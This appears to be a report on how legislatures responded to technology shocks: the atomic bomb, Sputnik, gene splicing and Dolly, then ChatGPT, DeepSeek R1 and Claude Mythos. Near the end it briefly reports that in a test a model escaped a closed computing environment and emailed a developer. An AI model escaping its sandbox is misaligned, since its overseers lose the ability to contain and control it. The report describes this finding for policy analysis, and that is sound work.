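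Attempts to pass an education law began before Sputnik. On the day the satellite first orbited, Stewart McClure, chief clerk of the Senate's education committee, sent a memo to its chairman, Lister Hill of Alabama. McClure pointed out that the Senate had passed education funding bills in each of the last three Congresses but that all of them had died in the House, according to a Senate history page quoted in STS Infrastructures. He suggested presenting the next one as a defence measure. Hill and Carl Elliott, an Alabama congressman, renamed it the National Defense Education Act, according to the U.S. Capitol Visitor Center. It became law on 2 September 1958.

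The earlier bills had run into quarrels that had little to do with science. Conservatives feared federal control of schools. Southern members feared that federal money would bring orders to desegregate, and religious groups disagreed about aid to church schools. Hill and Elliott avoided much of this conflict by leaving out money for school buildings and teachers' salaries. Their law paid for student loans, graduate fellowships and better teaching of science, mathematics and modern languages. It provided $887 million, according to The Hechinger Report.

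The word "defense" united people who had long wanted federal money for education with people who mainly wanted to beat the Soviet Union. Each group gave something up for the other's votes. Elliott had gone to Congress to create college scholarships, WHYY's *Why Sputnik's signal still reverberates in U.S. classrooms* reports, but the House replaced the bill's scholarships with loans. Students who took the loans had to sign loyalty oaths, as Bryn Mawr College's *Education in Crisis* notes, and several universities left the programme in protest.

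Sputnik is the clearest of the four cases of what Kingdon described, where advocates attach an existing proposal to a new problem. It gave Hill and Elliott an argument that persuaded members of Congress who had voted against the same kind of spending before, even though the satellite revealed nothing new about American schools.

### Gene splicing: the scientists who raised the alarm changed their minds

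Gene splicing, or recombinant DNA, means cutting out a piece of one organism's DNA and joining it to another's, often so that bacteria will copy it. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) traces the first worries to 1971. Janet Mertz, a graduate student at Stanford, told a summer course about a plan to put genes from a tumour virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The teacher feared the bacteria might escape and spread cancer, and Mertz dropped the experiment.

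On 26 July 1974 a group led by Mertz's supervisor, Paul Berg, asked scientists around the world to stop two kinds of experiment until they understood the risks: giving bacteria resistance genes that they did not already have, and joining genes from animal viruses to the small rings of DNA that bacteria copy. The following February, about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, and replaced the pause with safety rules. The organisers excluded military uses and the genetic engineering of people from the agenda, so the meeting treated gene splicing as a matter of laboratory safety.

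On 23 June 1976, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, issued guidelines based on the Asilomar rules. The guidelines banned some experiments and sorted others into four levels of precaution. Scientists who ignored them could lose their NIH grants, but private companies without grants did not face that penalty.

#### The Cambridge dispute

On the day the guidelines appeared, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a hearing on Harvard's plan to build a gene-splicing laboratory. Mayor Alfred Vellucci, who had picked fights with Harvard for years, asked why the university should do such work in one of the country's most crowded cities. Scheffler (2025) argues in *Asilomar Goes Underground* that Vellucci turned a question of national research policy into one of local public health, over which the city already had power. Left-wing scientists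 in the group Science for the People had helped by warning that the laboratory's exhaust would blow towards a nursery.

The council imposed a moratorium and set up a review board that included clerical workers, doctors and neighbourhood leaders. Scheffler puts the moratorium at three months, while *A Controversy On Tape* puts it at six. In early 1977 the board recommended letting the work go ahead under the NIH rules with some additions, and the council agreed. Time's *Doomsday* called the city's standards only slightly stricter than the federal ones, but David Baltimore, a Nobel Prize winner at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, complained that Cambridge forbade experiments that NIH allowed.

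#### Why the federal bills died

In spring 1977 a federal law on gene splicing looked likely. Environmental Law Reporter (1977) saw a near consensus that Congress would pass one and thought the main question was how strict it would be. Members of that Congress introduced twelve bills. A committee of federal agencies had concluded that only a statute could extend the guidelines to every laboratory, and on 1 April Senator Edward Kennedy introduced a bill based on its ideas. He then rewrote the bill to create a new regulatory commission.

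The scientists who had asked for caution were changing their minds. Specialists in infectious disease, whom the molecular biologists had barely consulted, thought it very unlikely that the weakened laboratory strain of *E. coli* could cause an epidemic. Roy Curtiss, who had helped to design the original rules, wrote NIH a long letter in April arguing for looser ones. In June, 137 participants at a research conference signed a letter to Congress against Kennedy's bill, according to Reason's *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain*. Sullivan noted at the time, in *Legislative the Laboratories*, that some of those lobbying against the strictest controls had been among the first to warn of the dangers.

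Supporters of a federal law also disagreed about whether it should override local rules. Harvard and other universities wanted a law that would stop more towns from acting as Cambridge had. The Harvard Crimson's *Playing to Win* reported that Harvard hired a lobbyist, drafted its own bill and joined an informal group called Friends of DNA. Environmental groups and Kennedy wanted communities to be free to set stricter rules. The House bill had a strong override clause and the Senate bill did not. No law would have satisfied both the universities and the environmentalists.

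A milder House bill would have applied the guidelines to everyone for two years, but it failed too. By then regulators had found another way to reach private laboratories. In *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*, Donald Fredrickson describes how the health secretary asked the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and other agencies to use their existing powers. Fredrickson was the director of NIH and plainly preferred guidelines to a law, so his account is not neutral. But the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981* also attributes the lack of a law to divisions in Congress between supporters of strong legislation, trust in scientists and local control.

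### Dolly: nearly everyone opposed cloning babies

On 24 February 1997, the day of the announcement about Dolly, President Bill Clinton asked a national ethics commission for advice. Eight days later, he barred federal agencies from paying for human cloning. The ban changed little because, as Clinton acknowledged, the government was not funding any such research (Associated Press, *Clinton bars federal research on human cloning*). Since 1996, Congress had also forbidden the health department to pay for creating human embryos for research (Johnson, 2003, *Human Cloning*).

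In June 1997 the commission called for a law against trying to create a child by cloning. The law would expire after three to five years unless Congress renewed it. Clinton proposed such a bill the same day, but no member of Congress introduced it that year. Then Richard Seed, a Chicago physicist, announced a plan to clone people, and in February 1998 Republican leaders brought a new bill to the Senate floor without a committee hearing.

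The technique that produced Dolly places the nucleus of an ordinary body cell in an egg whose own nucleus has been removed. If the egg develops into an embryo and a doctor places it in a womb, it could become a cloned baby. Researchers hoped instead to grow replacement tissue from the embryo's stem cells. Removing those cells after a few days would destroy the embryo. The Republican bill, sponsored by Kit Bond and Bill Frist, banned the creation of cloned human embryos for either purpose. Dianne Feinstein and Edward Kennedy offered a rival bill that banned cloning babies for ten years and allowed the research.

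The Congressional Record's *Human Cloning Prohibition Act* (1998) shows how little senators disagreed about cloning babies. Connie Mack, a Florida Republican, listed the cancers in his family, said "We are all against human cloning" and asked colleagues to vote against the cloture motion that would have let the Senate take up the bill. Strom Thurmond, a conservative Republican from South Carolina, mentioned a daughter with diabetes and wanted hearings first. Dianne Feinstein cited 27 Nobel laureates. The motion needed 60 votes and failed 42 to 54.

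Abortion shaped the two coalitions. Anti-abortion groups and religious conservatives backed the Bond-Frist bill because they regarded the embryo as a human being. Patient groups, medical researchers and biotechnology companies opposed it because it threatened possible treatments. Kaeser writes in *Nationwide Human Cloning Ban Stymied as Impact Beyond Stated Goal Is Debated* that supporters of abortion rights worried that a law protecting embryos a few days old would weaken the legal case for abortion. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Failure to Pass Federal Cloning legislation, 1997-2003* found that all 42 votes for the bill came from Republicans who opposed abortion.

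The industry had less reason to want a law than its public position suggested. It officially supported the Feinstein-Kennedy bill, but the Center for Genetics and Society, which campaigned for a ban on cloning babies, says the industry did nothing to get that bill passed after the Republican bill failed. The Center for Public Integrity's *Lobbying, old-time politics block legislation on human cloning* reports that the industry's trade body thought the funding ban and the FDA's existing powers were enough.

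#### How a popular ban can lose

Suppose all 100 senators would vote to ban cloned babies if that were the only question. Forty-five also want to ban research cloning and would rather have no law than one that permits it. Another 45 want to protect the research and would rather have no law than one that forbids it. The other ten would accept either a ban on both or a ban on cloned babies alone. Each bill then gets 55 votes, a majority but not the 60 needed to overcome a filibuster.

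Some people did hold the first group's preference, though it sounds odd. Joel Brind, a biology professor whose letter Bond read into the record, called a law that allowed cloned embryos but required their destruction "worse than no legislation at all". In that view, the narrow ban gave official approval to what opponents of embryo research most objected to, so it was not a partial win for them.

The same thing happened after 2000, when two teams said they would try to clone people. The House passed a broad ban in July 2001 by 265 to 162. Two hundred Republicans and 63 Democrats voted for it, according to Beliefnet's *House Votes to Ban Human Cloning* (2001), and the House rejected a narrower version by 249 to 178. It passed a broad ban again in February 2003, by 241 to 155. The Senate did not vote on either ban the House passed. In 2002 the broad and narrow bills each appeared to be a few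 votes short of even a simple majority in the Senate, and attempts at compromise failed.

Members of Congress introduced about 44 cloning bills in the years after Dolly, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *In Congress, a cloning stalemate*. The New Atlantis' *Cloning Policy in the United States* (2015) found that the country still had no federal law against human cloning eighteen years after the announcement. But five states had passed their own bans by early 2002, according to Sonfield's *Not Waiting for Congress to Act*.

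### Britain: 19 days, or nearly five years

Britain had debated embryo research before Dolly was born, and a 1990 act allowed it under licence from a national authority. The authority could stop anyone from cloning a baby by refusing a licence. In January 2001 Parliament approved regulations that extended the permitted research to stem cells and treated cloning as part of the same system.

The ProLife Alliance, an anti-abortion group, challenged this in court. The 1990 act defined an embryo as the product of fertilisation, which cloning does not involve. On 15 November 2001 a High Court judge agreed that cloned embryos fell outside the act, which left all cloning unregulated. Gillott (2001), in *Phoney debate about cloning*, thought the ruling might force Parliament to reopen the whole 1990 act, as anti-abortion campaigners had long hoped.

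The government avoided that by introducing a very short bill six days later. The bill created one offence, placing in a woman an embryo made other than by fertilisation, with a maximum sentence of ten years in prison. The House of Lords passed it on 26 November, and the House of Commons took it through every stage on 29 November. It became law on 4 December, according to the Department of Health's *Human Reproductive Cloning Act 2001* (2001). The government left the question of research cloning to its appeal, which it eventually won.

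This was roughly the narrow ban that Congress could not pass. Parliament had settled the question of embryo research separately, so members could vote against cloned babies without also voting on research. A British government with a majority also controls the timetable and faces no filibuster.

The interval depends heavily on the starting point. Britain passed its law 19 days after the ruling but 1,744 days after Dolly. For most of the longer period, ministers believed that the 1990 act already covered the problem. They acted because they had suddenly lost a rule, not because cloning had advanced.

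### Which explanation fits?

| | Atomic bomb | Sputnik | Gene splicing | Dolly | Britain, 2001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| National law within a year | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes, after the ruling |
| Foreign enemy | In the background | Yes | No | No | No |
| Proposal ready early | Yes, but it failed | Yes | No | Yes, within months | Yes |
| Law mainly spends money | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Tolerable alternative to a law | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
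| Tied to an older moral dispute | No | Sponsors avoided it | Weakly | Strongly | Sponsors avoided it |

A foreign enemy explains the education law much better than it explains the other laws. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs in 1946, and the main dispute was between American soldiers and civilians. Fear of Soviet spies made the Atomic Energy Act stricter but did not start the legislative process. Britain acted quickly without a foreign enemy. Having an enemy seems most useful for winning the support of legislators who would otherwise vote no.

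Ready proposals helped, as Kingdon would expect, but they were not enough. The Army's draft was available within weeks of Hiroshima and lost to one that its opponents wrote afterwards. After Dolly, senators had a commission's recommendations, a presidential proposal and two finished bills, but passed nothing. The lack of a ready bill may have hurt supporters of gene-splicing rules more. The first bill appeared thirty months after the call for a pause, when the evidence was already becoming more reassuring.

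#### Spending money and forbidding things

Spending laws are easier to agree on than bans because legislators can add programmes until enough members have something to vote for, and can settle disagreements about money by splitting the difference. The education act, for example, combined loans, fellowships, science teaching and language courses. To write a ban, legislators must define what it prohibits, and who loses depends on that definition. The cloning bills failed because legislators disagreed about whether "cloning" included making an embryo for research.

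A restrictive law can pass quickly if it leaves alone what powerful groups are already doing or hope to do soon. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave the American government a monopoly over the material for bombs and punished people for sharing restricted information. Britain's cloning act consisted only of a ban. Few organised groups stood to lose from either law, because no company was selling atomic power in 1946 and no respectable British scientist wanted to clone a baby.

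The government can also restrict research without outlawing it, by refusing to fund it. Clinton was able to bar federal money for cloning in eight days, and Congress renewed its ban on funding embryo research every year by attaching it to a large, must-pass spending bill. A member who disliked the ban would have had to block the whole health budget to stop it. But the same members could not agree on a criminal law covering private laboratories.

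#### Self-regulation as a substitute for law

The row on alternatives best matches the results. Nobody outside the Army wanted its wartime control of atomic energy to continue, and no voluntary scheme could build a space agency or lend money to students. In Britain, the court had just removed the existing rule. In the gene-splicing and cloning cases, by contrast, opponents of a bill could point to an alternative already in place.

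Congress still tried to legislate after the NIH issued its guidelines. The first Senate bill came eight months later, and the main argument for a law was that the guidelines did not cover private laboratories. When the bills later ran into trouble, the guidelines meant that legislators could abandon them without leaving gene splicing uncontrolled.

The NIH system was also only partly "self-regulation". Scientists wrote most of the rules, but a federal agency issued them and could take away a researcher's funding. When Martin Cline, a doctor in California, tried gene therapy on two patients without permission in 1980, NIH imposed penalties that affected his existing grants and made new ones harder to get. The system did not prevent every breach. Yi describes how scientists at the University of California, San Francisco used DNA material that NIH had not yet certified, learned of the breach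 in February 1977 and carried on for another month before eventually destroying the results.

The guidelines lasted partly because the danger turned out to be smaller than scientists had feared. NIH relaxed them starting in January 1979, and Fredrickson valued the ability to change them as evidence came in. If an accident had made people ill in 1978, the guidelines would have looked like a failure, and a law would probably have followed.

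There was no federal statute on gene splicing, but Scheffler counts about ninety communities around Boston that had passed binding rules on it by 2024. Some companies came to prefer a strict rule to an uncertain one. Biogen, an early biotechnology company, chose Cambridge in 1980 although it had stricter rules than its neighbours, because, as one of its executives explained, the battle there "has been fought", while other towns were still unpredictable. Biogen then helped to revise the ordinance and accepted inspections in return for not having to reapply every year.

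Cloning had a weaker substitute for a law. The FDA claimed the power to stop anyone from cloning a baby, and Feinstein cited this claim when she argued that the Senate need not hurry. But the agency could consider only whether cloning was safe and effective, not whether it was right. Its claim was enough for senators who wanted more time, but didn't address other senators' objections to destroying embryos.

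#### Old quarrels

The older moral dispute over abortion best explains why Congress failed to ban cloning after Dolly. In Sabatier's terms, abortion involves deep core beliefs, which a new laboratory technique is unlikely to change. Avoiding older disputes also helps explain the law that followed Sputnik, since Hill and Elliott succeeded by keeping their bill away from race and religion. Gene splicing had moral critics too, and protesters at a scientific meeting in Washington in March 1977 chanted that they would not be cloned. But the gene-splicing bills dealt with safety and local control, on which members could have compromised more easily.

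The cases suggest that a capability shock produces a statute when the groups with the power to block the bill prefer it to the status quo. This explanation fits all five rows of the first table. But like Kingdon's theory, it is too easy to fit to events afterward, unless researchers establish before the vote what each group would do if nothing passed.

### How far the comparison with AI can go

These four shocks are a poor sample because they were chosen for being famous. The table also lists more explanations than American cases, so the cases cannot show which explanations are right. Several of the entries are judgements by someone who already knows the result. Congress also enacted a larger share of its bills in the 1940s than in the 1990s, which could explain part of the difference between the first two cases, the atomic bomb and Sputnik, and the last one, Dolly.

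The first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation was born in July 1978. In 1979 an ethics board told the American government that it could fund research on the technique, but the health department never adopted the advice and let the board lapse in 1980. The department's own regulations required the board's review, so funding stayed blocked until Congress removed the requirement in 1993. This case fits the pattern too, because there was an alternative to a new law and a link to the abortion dispute. But it also shows that government inaction can restrict a technology for more than a decade.

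Each episode differs from AI in important ways. The government built the atomic bomb in secret and owned everything needed to make another, while private companies build frontier models and sell access to them. An AI law on the scale of the 1946 Act would take something valuable from those companies. The scientists' campaign is a closer parallel, because in both cases the people who understood the technology best disagreed in public about how to control it.

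When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, American politicians compared it to Sputnik. But in 1957, federal money was the obvious answer because no private company was going to build a space programme. AI companies already attract enormous private investment, so a government that wants to help them may offer power supplies or lighter rules instead of grants.

Gene splicing resembles AI in its uncertain hazards and in experts' calls for a pause. The main difference is that NIH could enforce its guidelines by threatening to cut researchers' funding. No agency funds most frontier AI research, so none can enforce guidelines this way. Evidence about laboratory bacteria also stayed relevant because the bacteria changed little, whereas reassuring tests of one AI model may be weak evidence about a more capable one released six months later.

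After Dolly, people most feared that someone would create a cloned child, and almost nobody wanted that to happen. But in 1998 senators struggled to write a ban that would prevent it without also stopping valued research that used the same technique. AI also has uses that almost nobody wants, such as helping to make biological weapons, and a narrow ban on those might win support from nearly everyone. Such a ban would be even harder to write for general-purpose AI models, because the same model can help a chemist, a student and a criminal.

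## Why did ChatGPT bring calls for rules and DeepSeek calls to race?

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, US senators discussed licensing AI models, and President Biden ordered companies to report their safety tests. After China's DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, American politicians talked mostly about staying ahead of China. ChatGPT's effect is the best measured of any AI milestone's, because researchers happened to survey officials a few months before its release and again afterwards.

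### How local officials' views changed

*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) surveyed elected officials in American counties, municipalities and townships with more than 1,000 residents. CivicPulse, a non-profit that polls officials, drew a random sample from its national list for each of two waves. The first wave, from 1 April to 29 May 2022, had 524 respondents, and the second, from 9 May to 20 June 2023, had 504. Both groups answered the same questions, including whether they agreed that the government should regulate AI.

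| Agreed that government should regulate AI | 2022 | 2023 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All officials | 56% | 74% | +18 points |
| Republicans | 43% | 68% | +25 points |
| Democrats | 75% | 84% | +9 points |
| Gap between the parties | 32 points | 16 points | −16 points |

The gap between the parties halved, partly because support among Democrats had less room to rise. This narrowing is less certain than the overall increase. Hatz and colleagues ran a regression that used the full five-point answer scale, weighted the sample and corrected for the large number of tests. It showed a significant rise in support between the two years, but no significant difference between the parties' increases. A simple calculation from the raw percentages would make the narrowing unlikely to be chance, with a margin of error of about 11 points either way.

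The new support was mostly for the idea that somebody should regulate AI. Support for particular policies, such as a tax on robots or bias audits of hiring software, did not change significantly. Neither did officials' expectations about AI's effects on jobs, surveillance or misinformation between 2025 and 2050, though the share who expected AI's overall effect by 2100 to be negative rose from 35% to 55%. Across both waves, 57% thought their own government was unlikely to make decisions about AI in the next few years, and 54% did not feel informed enough to make them.

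Sabatier's theory of coalitions would predict nearly the reverse, since views on details should shift more easily than views on whether government should act. Perhaps many officials had no settled view of AI to defend in 2022.

The survey cannot show that ChatGPT caused the change. Each wave had different respondents, so we can't tell whether anyone changed their mind. The second sample was slightly more Republican than the first (59% versus 55%), which should have lowered support for regulation, but the two groups may have differed in other ways the survey did not record.

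A bigger problem is that the two waves began more than a year apart. Image generators became popular in the summer of 2022. GPT-4 and the open letter calling for a pause both came in March 2023. On 16 May, while officials were answering the second survey, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked senators to create an agency to license powerful models. Two weeks later, hundreds of researchers and executives signed a statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI with the risks of pandemics and nuclear war. Some of these events might not have happened without ChatGPT, but officials who had never used it would still have heard about them. To isolate the effect of the release, researchers would have needed to survey the same people each time, run several earlier waves to show the existing trend, and ask a comparison question about another technology.

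### Twice as many bills and one federal law

Congress paid attention fairly quickly. On 26 January 2023, 57 days after ChatGPT's release, Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced a non-binding resolution, written by ChatGPT, urging Congress to focus on AI. House and Senate committees both held hearings on AI on 8 March, 98 days after the release. The May hearing with Altman attracted far more notice, largely because a company was asking Congress to regulate its own product. In September, Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, proposed a framework under which an independent body would license the most advanced models.

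Chuck Schumer, the Senate's Democratic leader, organised nine private forums between September and December 2023. More than 150 executives, researchers, union leaders and campaigners took part. In May 2024, 532 days after ChatGPT's release, he and three colleagues from both parties published a "roadmap". They urged Congress to spend $32 billion a year on non-military AI research and left the committees to write bills about the risks.

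Members of Congress proposed 88 AI bills in 2022 and 181 in 2023, according to Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (2024), and one of the 181 passed. The report attributes the increase to growing public awareness of systems such as ChatGPT, which is probably part of the reason. Some of the increase would have happened without ChatGPT, because 2023 was the first year of a two-year Congress. Members usually introduce more bills in the first year because unfinished bills die at the end of the second.

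By 21 September 2023, state legislators had introduced 191 AI bills that year and enacted 14 of them, according to the *2023 State AI Legislation Summary* (2023) from BSA, a trade group for software companies. BSA calls this a 440% increase in bills, which implies about 35 the year before. Stanford HAI found a smaller rise in bills, from 61 to 150, but counted more laws, at 38.

| Count of state AI bills in 2023 | Introduced | Enacted | Share enacted |
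|---|---|---|---|
| BSA, to 21 September | 191 | 14 | 7% |
| Stanford HAI, full year | 150 | 38 | 25% |

A year later, Stanford HAI's *Policy and Governance* (2025) reported 49 state AI laws for 2023. The totals depend on what each organisation counts as an AI bill, so only the direction of change is reliable.

The subjects of the bills also weaken the link to ChatGPT. BSA classed only four of the 191 as bills on generative AI, which produces text, images or sound. Another 37 dealt with deepfakes (realistic fake pictures, videos or recordings of people), and six of those became law. Most of the other new laws set up study groups or covered the government's own use of AI. Only California and the District of Columbia considered comprehensive rules. ChatGPT may have made legislators more willing to vote for these bills, but few of the bills would have applied to it.

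Activity kept growing after the first year, and by February 2024 state legislators were introducing about 50 AI bills a week, according to Axios' *States are introducing 50 AI-related bills per week* (2024). Axios thought many legislators were determined not to repeat their inaction on social media, which suggests that regret over that inaction also contributed to the surge.

### Biden's order and what survived it

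The White House acted before Congress. On 21 July 2023, 233 days after ChatGPT's release, seven companies promised Biden that they would test their models before release, share information about risks and disclose when content was AI-generated. Biden's executive order on AI followed on 30 October and required developers to share safety test results for systems above a certain threshold (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). His former deputy chief of staff said that a *Mission: Impossible* film about a rogue AI had added to the president's worries.

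The opening of the White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) lists the harms that irresponsible use of AI could cause or worsen: fraud, discrimination, bias, disinformation, lost jobs, weaker competition and risks to national security. Such a list could appeal to civil rights groups, unions and defence officials alike without any mention of China.

President Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI on 20 January 2025. It was one of 78 actions he cancelled in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). No recent AI event prompted the revocation. The Republican platform had promised it in July 2024, and the law firm Wiley noted in *President Trump Revokes Biden Administration's AI EO* (2025) that Republicans had signalled the move for months.

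Three days later, Trump made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". His order gave advisers 180 days to write an action plan (Federal Register, 2025). It also required them to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and to suspend, revise or cancel whatever conflicted with the new policy.

The compulsory part of Biden's AI policy was the least durable. The Commerce Department proposed a permanent reporting rule for AI developers in September 2024 but never completed it, so the duty to report ended with Biden's executive order. Trump's order called for the revision of two memos on how agencies use and buy AI, but their April 2025 replacements kept the chief AI officers whom agencies had appointed under Biden.

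The AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, also survived. It launched a day or so after Biden's order, but Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Trump's Week One Actions on AI* explains that it rested on older Commerce Department powers. In June 2025 the administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and shifted its work towards standards, national security and competitiveness, according to the AI Governance Handbook's *US Federal*. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* also notes that some tasks in a June 2026 order resemble tasks in the Biden order that Trump revoked.

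### DeepSeek: a market crash and a famous comparison

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, the day Trump took office. Anyone could download the model for free, and it did about as well on reasoning tests as o1, a leading OpenAI model. DeepSeek had said that the final training run for the model R1 was built on cost about $5.6 million. That figure left out salaries, earlier experiments and chip purchases, but many people took it as the full cost of matching the best American companies.

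For several days, mainly specialists paid attention to R1's release. Then DeepSeek's app reached the top of Apple's American download chart, and investors began to wonder whether AI companies would need as many expensive chips as they had planned to buy. On 27 January, shares in Nvidia, the main maker of those chips, fell 17%. The company lost nearly $600 billion in value, the largest one-day loss for any company at that point. The day before, the investor Marc Andreessen had called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment", and other commentators and politicians repeated the comparison. Trump called the release a "wake-up call" for American industry.

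Politicians then proposed a great deal and enacted rather little.

| Date in 2025 | Step | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 29 January | Hawley introduces a bill to cut ties with China over AI | Only proposed |
| 31 January | Texas bans DeepSeek on state government devices | In force |
| Early February | House members introduce a ban on DeepSeek on all federal devices | Only proposed |
| 10 and 11 February | New York and Virginia ban DeepSeek on state devices | In force |
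| April | The US government requires a licence to sell Nvidia's H20 chip to China | In force, then reversed in July |
| 18 December | The annual defence act tells the Defense Department to keep DeepSeek off its systems | Law |

Device bans came quickly because governments can decide what their own employees install. Congress had banned TikTok, a Chinese-owned video app, from federal devices in December 2022, so the sponsors of the DeepSeek bill had a model to copy. The bill did not pass as a separate law, but the clause in the defence act achieved part of its aim 332 days after R1's release.

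Hawley's far more ambitious bill would have banned trade in AI technology with China, joint research with Chinese institutions, and American investment in Chinese AI. Critics warned that its ban on imports could make it a crime to download a model such as R1.

#### Did the chip controls fail?

Since October 2022, the United States had restricted sales of the most powerful AI chips to China. DeepSeek said it had trained R1's base model on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips, which Nvidia had made weaker to comply with the restrictions. Opponents concluded that the restrictions had failed, because scarcity had pushed Chinese engineers to use chips more efficiently and American companies had lost sales to Chinese competitors.

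Supporters of export controls drew the opposite lesson. The H800 chip had been legal to sell to China until October 2023, so R1 was weak evidence of how well the later, tighter rules worked. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in an essay that R1's low cost was roughly in line with the normal fall in the price of AI, and that a company with more chips would still build a better model. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had also helped their case in 2024 when he said that the company's problem was access to advanced chips, not money.

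The supporters had the stronger argument about R1 itself, but one model was not enough to show how the controls would work over a decade. Both sides could cite R1, as both sides had cited the accident at Three Mile Island. The administration then restricted H20 sales to China in April 2025, allowed them again in July, and agreed in December to let Nvidia sell the more powerful H200 there.

### The race argument is older than DeepSeek

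Some politicians were worried about competition with China in AI before ChatGPT's release, so it is too simple to say that ChatGPT made them think about safety and DeepSeek made them think about China. Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, warned at a Senate hearing in 2016 that the United States must not cede leadership in AI to China and Russia, according to Roll Call's *Winning the AI ‘arms race’ holds appeal for both parties*. The first chip controls came into force almost two months before ChatGPT's release.

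Rivalry was also part of the response to ChatGPT. Stanford HAI's list of events from 2023 includes a bill to help the Defense Department buy AI tools for cyber defence and another to create a commission that would reduce risks and preserve American leadership. In July 2023 the Senate voted 91 to 6 to make companies report certain investments in Chinese technology, including AI. Congress dropped that measure from the year's defence act but passed a stronger version in December 2025. The Commerce Department tightened the chip controls on 17 October 2023, 13 days before Biden signed the order on AI safety.

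Calls for rules continued after DeepSeek. Hawley and Blumenthal proposed compulsory testing of advanced AI systems in September 2025. State legislatures enacted a record 150 AI laws that year, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), even as federal policy moved towards deregulation.

Politicians have also used the argument about a race with China to support very different policies. Roll Call describes Republicans using it in 2025 and 2026 to call for less regulation, faster permits and more coal power for data centres. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used it to oppose the administration's chip sales to China. Joe Khawam, a former State Department lawyer, told Roll Call that the competition was real but that people used it to "unlock" policies that should be judged on their own merits. At a hearing in January 2026, Blake Moore,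 a Utah Republican, complained that members kept invoking the race without saying what strategy they had.

The responses to ChatGPT and DeepSeek differed in emphasis. In 2023, the most prominent federal proposals would have regulated American developers, though there were also measures against China. In early 2025, measures against China were more prominent than proposals to regulate American developers.

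### What explains the change of emphasis?

The developer's nationality mattered because it limited what American law could do. Congress could have required OpenAI to test its models or apply for a licence, but it had no practical way to impose the same duties on a Chinese laboratory that had already published its model. It could only restrict Americans' use of the model, limit DeepSeek's access to chips, or help American companies compete. Hawley proposed licensing after ChatGPT and cutting ties with China after R1, and later returned to testing for American developers. Because one senator made all these proposals, differences in party or personality cannot explain the changes.

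Party control also changed, from Democrats holding the White House and the Senate in 2023 to Republicans holding the White House and both chambers in January 2025. DeepSeek did not cause the federal government's change of course. Trump had already revoked Biden's order and announced the policy of dominance before the market crash on 27 January. R1 did give the administration a better argument for the change.

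But party also explains only part of the difference. A Democrat, Josh Gottheimer, co-sponsored the House bill on DeepSeek, and Elizabeth Warren joined Hawley in asking for stricter chip controls. In Hatz and colleagues' survey of local officials, 68% of Republicans favoured government regulation of AI in 2023. However, the survey ended before DeepSeek, and local officials' views may differ from those of party leaders in Washington.

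Politicians also had a more settled definition of the problem in 2025 than in 2023. In 2023 they were still arguing over which dangers of AI to address. *Federal Legislative Proposals Pertaining to Generative AI (118th)* (Lenhart, 2023) identified the main change that year as a new division between "near-term" and "existential" risks. Supporters of regulation could agree that AI was dangerous and still want different bills. By 2025 both parties already accepted the idea of a race with China, and the comparison with Sputnik fitted it. Their agreement did not extend to policy, as the dispute over chips soon showed.

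The availability of ready proposals explains how quickly lawmakers responded better than it explains whether they called for rules or a race. Tech Policy Press' *Welcome to Session 2 of the 118th US Congress* points out that Congress had dozens of proposals relevant to generative AI when ChatGPT appeared, including major bills from the previous Congress. But lawmakers "started from scratch" on AI, while privacy, competition and social media bills struggled for attention. Schumer's forums then took up much of the period when interest was highest. After R1, officials could copy the TikTok ban or use export powers they already had. Hawley's bill came nine days after R1's release, and Texas's ban came after eleven. These steps were also easier, since telling employees to delete an app requires much less agreement than deciding how to license an industry.

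The developer's nationality was probably the main influence on which measures seemed sensible, and the change of government probably mattered most to how Washington treated American companies. ChatGPT and DeepSeek alone cannot prove this, because the developer, the party in power and the available proposals all changed between them. A startling advance by an American company under a Republican president would help separate the effects of these factors, and Anthropic announced one in 2026.

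## What did the White House do after Claude Mythos and the AI incidents of 2026?

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company did not release it to the public. President Trump had spent his first year back in office removing AI rules, but 56 days after the announcement he signed an order inviting developers to let the government examine such models early. By December his administration had also restricted two Anthropic models for 18 days, signed a safety accord with six companies and agreed a deadline for hiring outside auditors. Of these measures, only the restriction legally bound an AI developer.

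### From the announcement to a cancelled ceremony

*When Models Are so Capable They Can't Be Released* (Forrest, 2026) reports that Anthropic's tests found weaknesses in every operating system and every web browser. In one test, researchers asked the model to try to escape from a closed computing environment. It escaped and then emailed one of its developers. Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave access to a small group of organisations that run or supply critical infrastructure, so that they could repair their software before attackers had similar tools.

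Financial officials reacted within weeks. In April, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called the chiefs of the big banks to an urgent meeting to warn them about Mythos, according to Binkley and O'Brien (2026) in *Trump says he's calling off widely anticipated order to rein in AI*. On 30 April the administration blocked an expansion of Project Glasswing, according to Lee (2026) in *The AI Safety Executive Order That Wasn't*.

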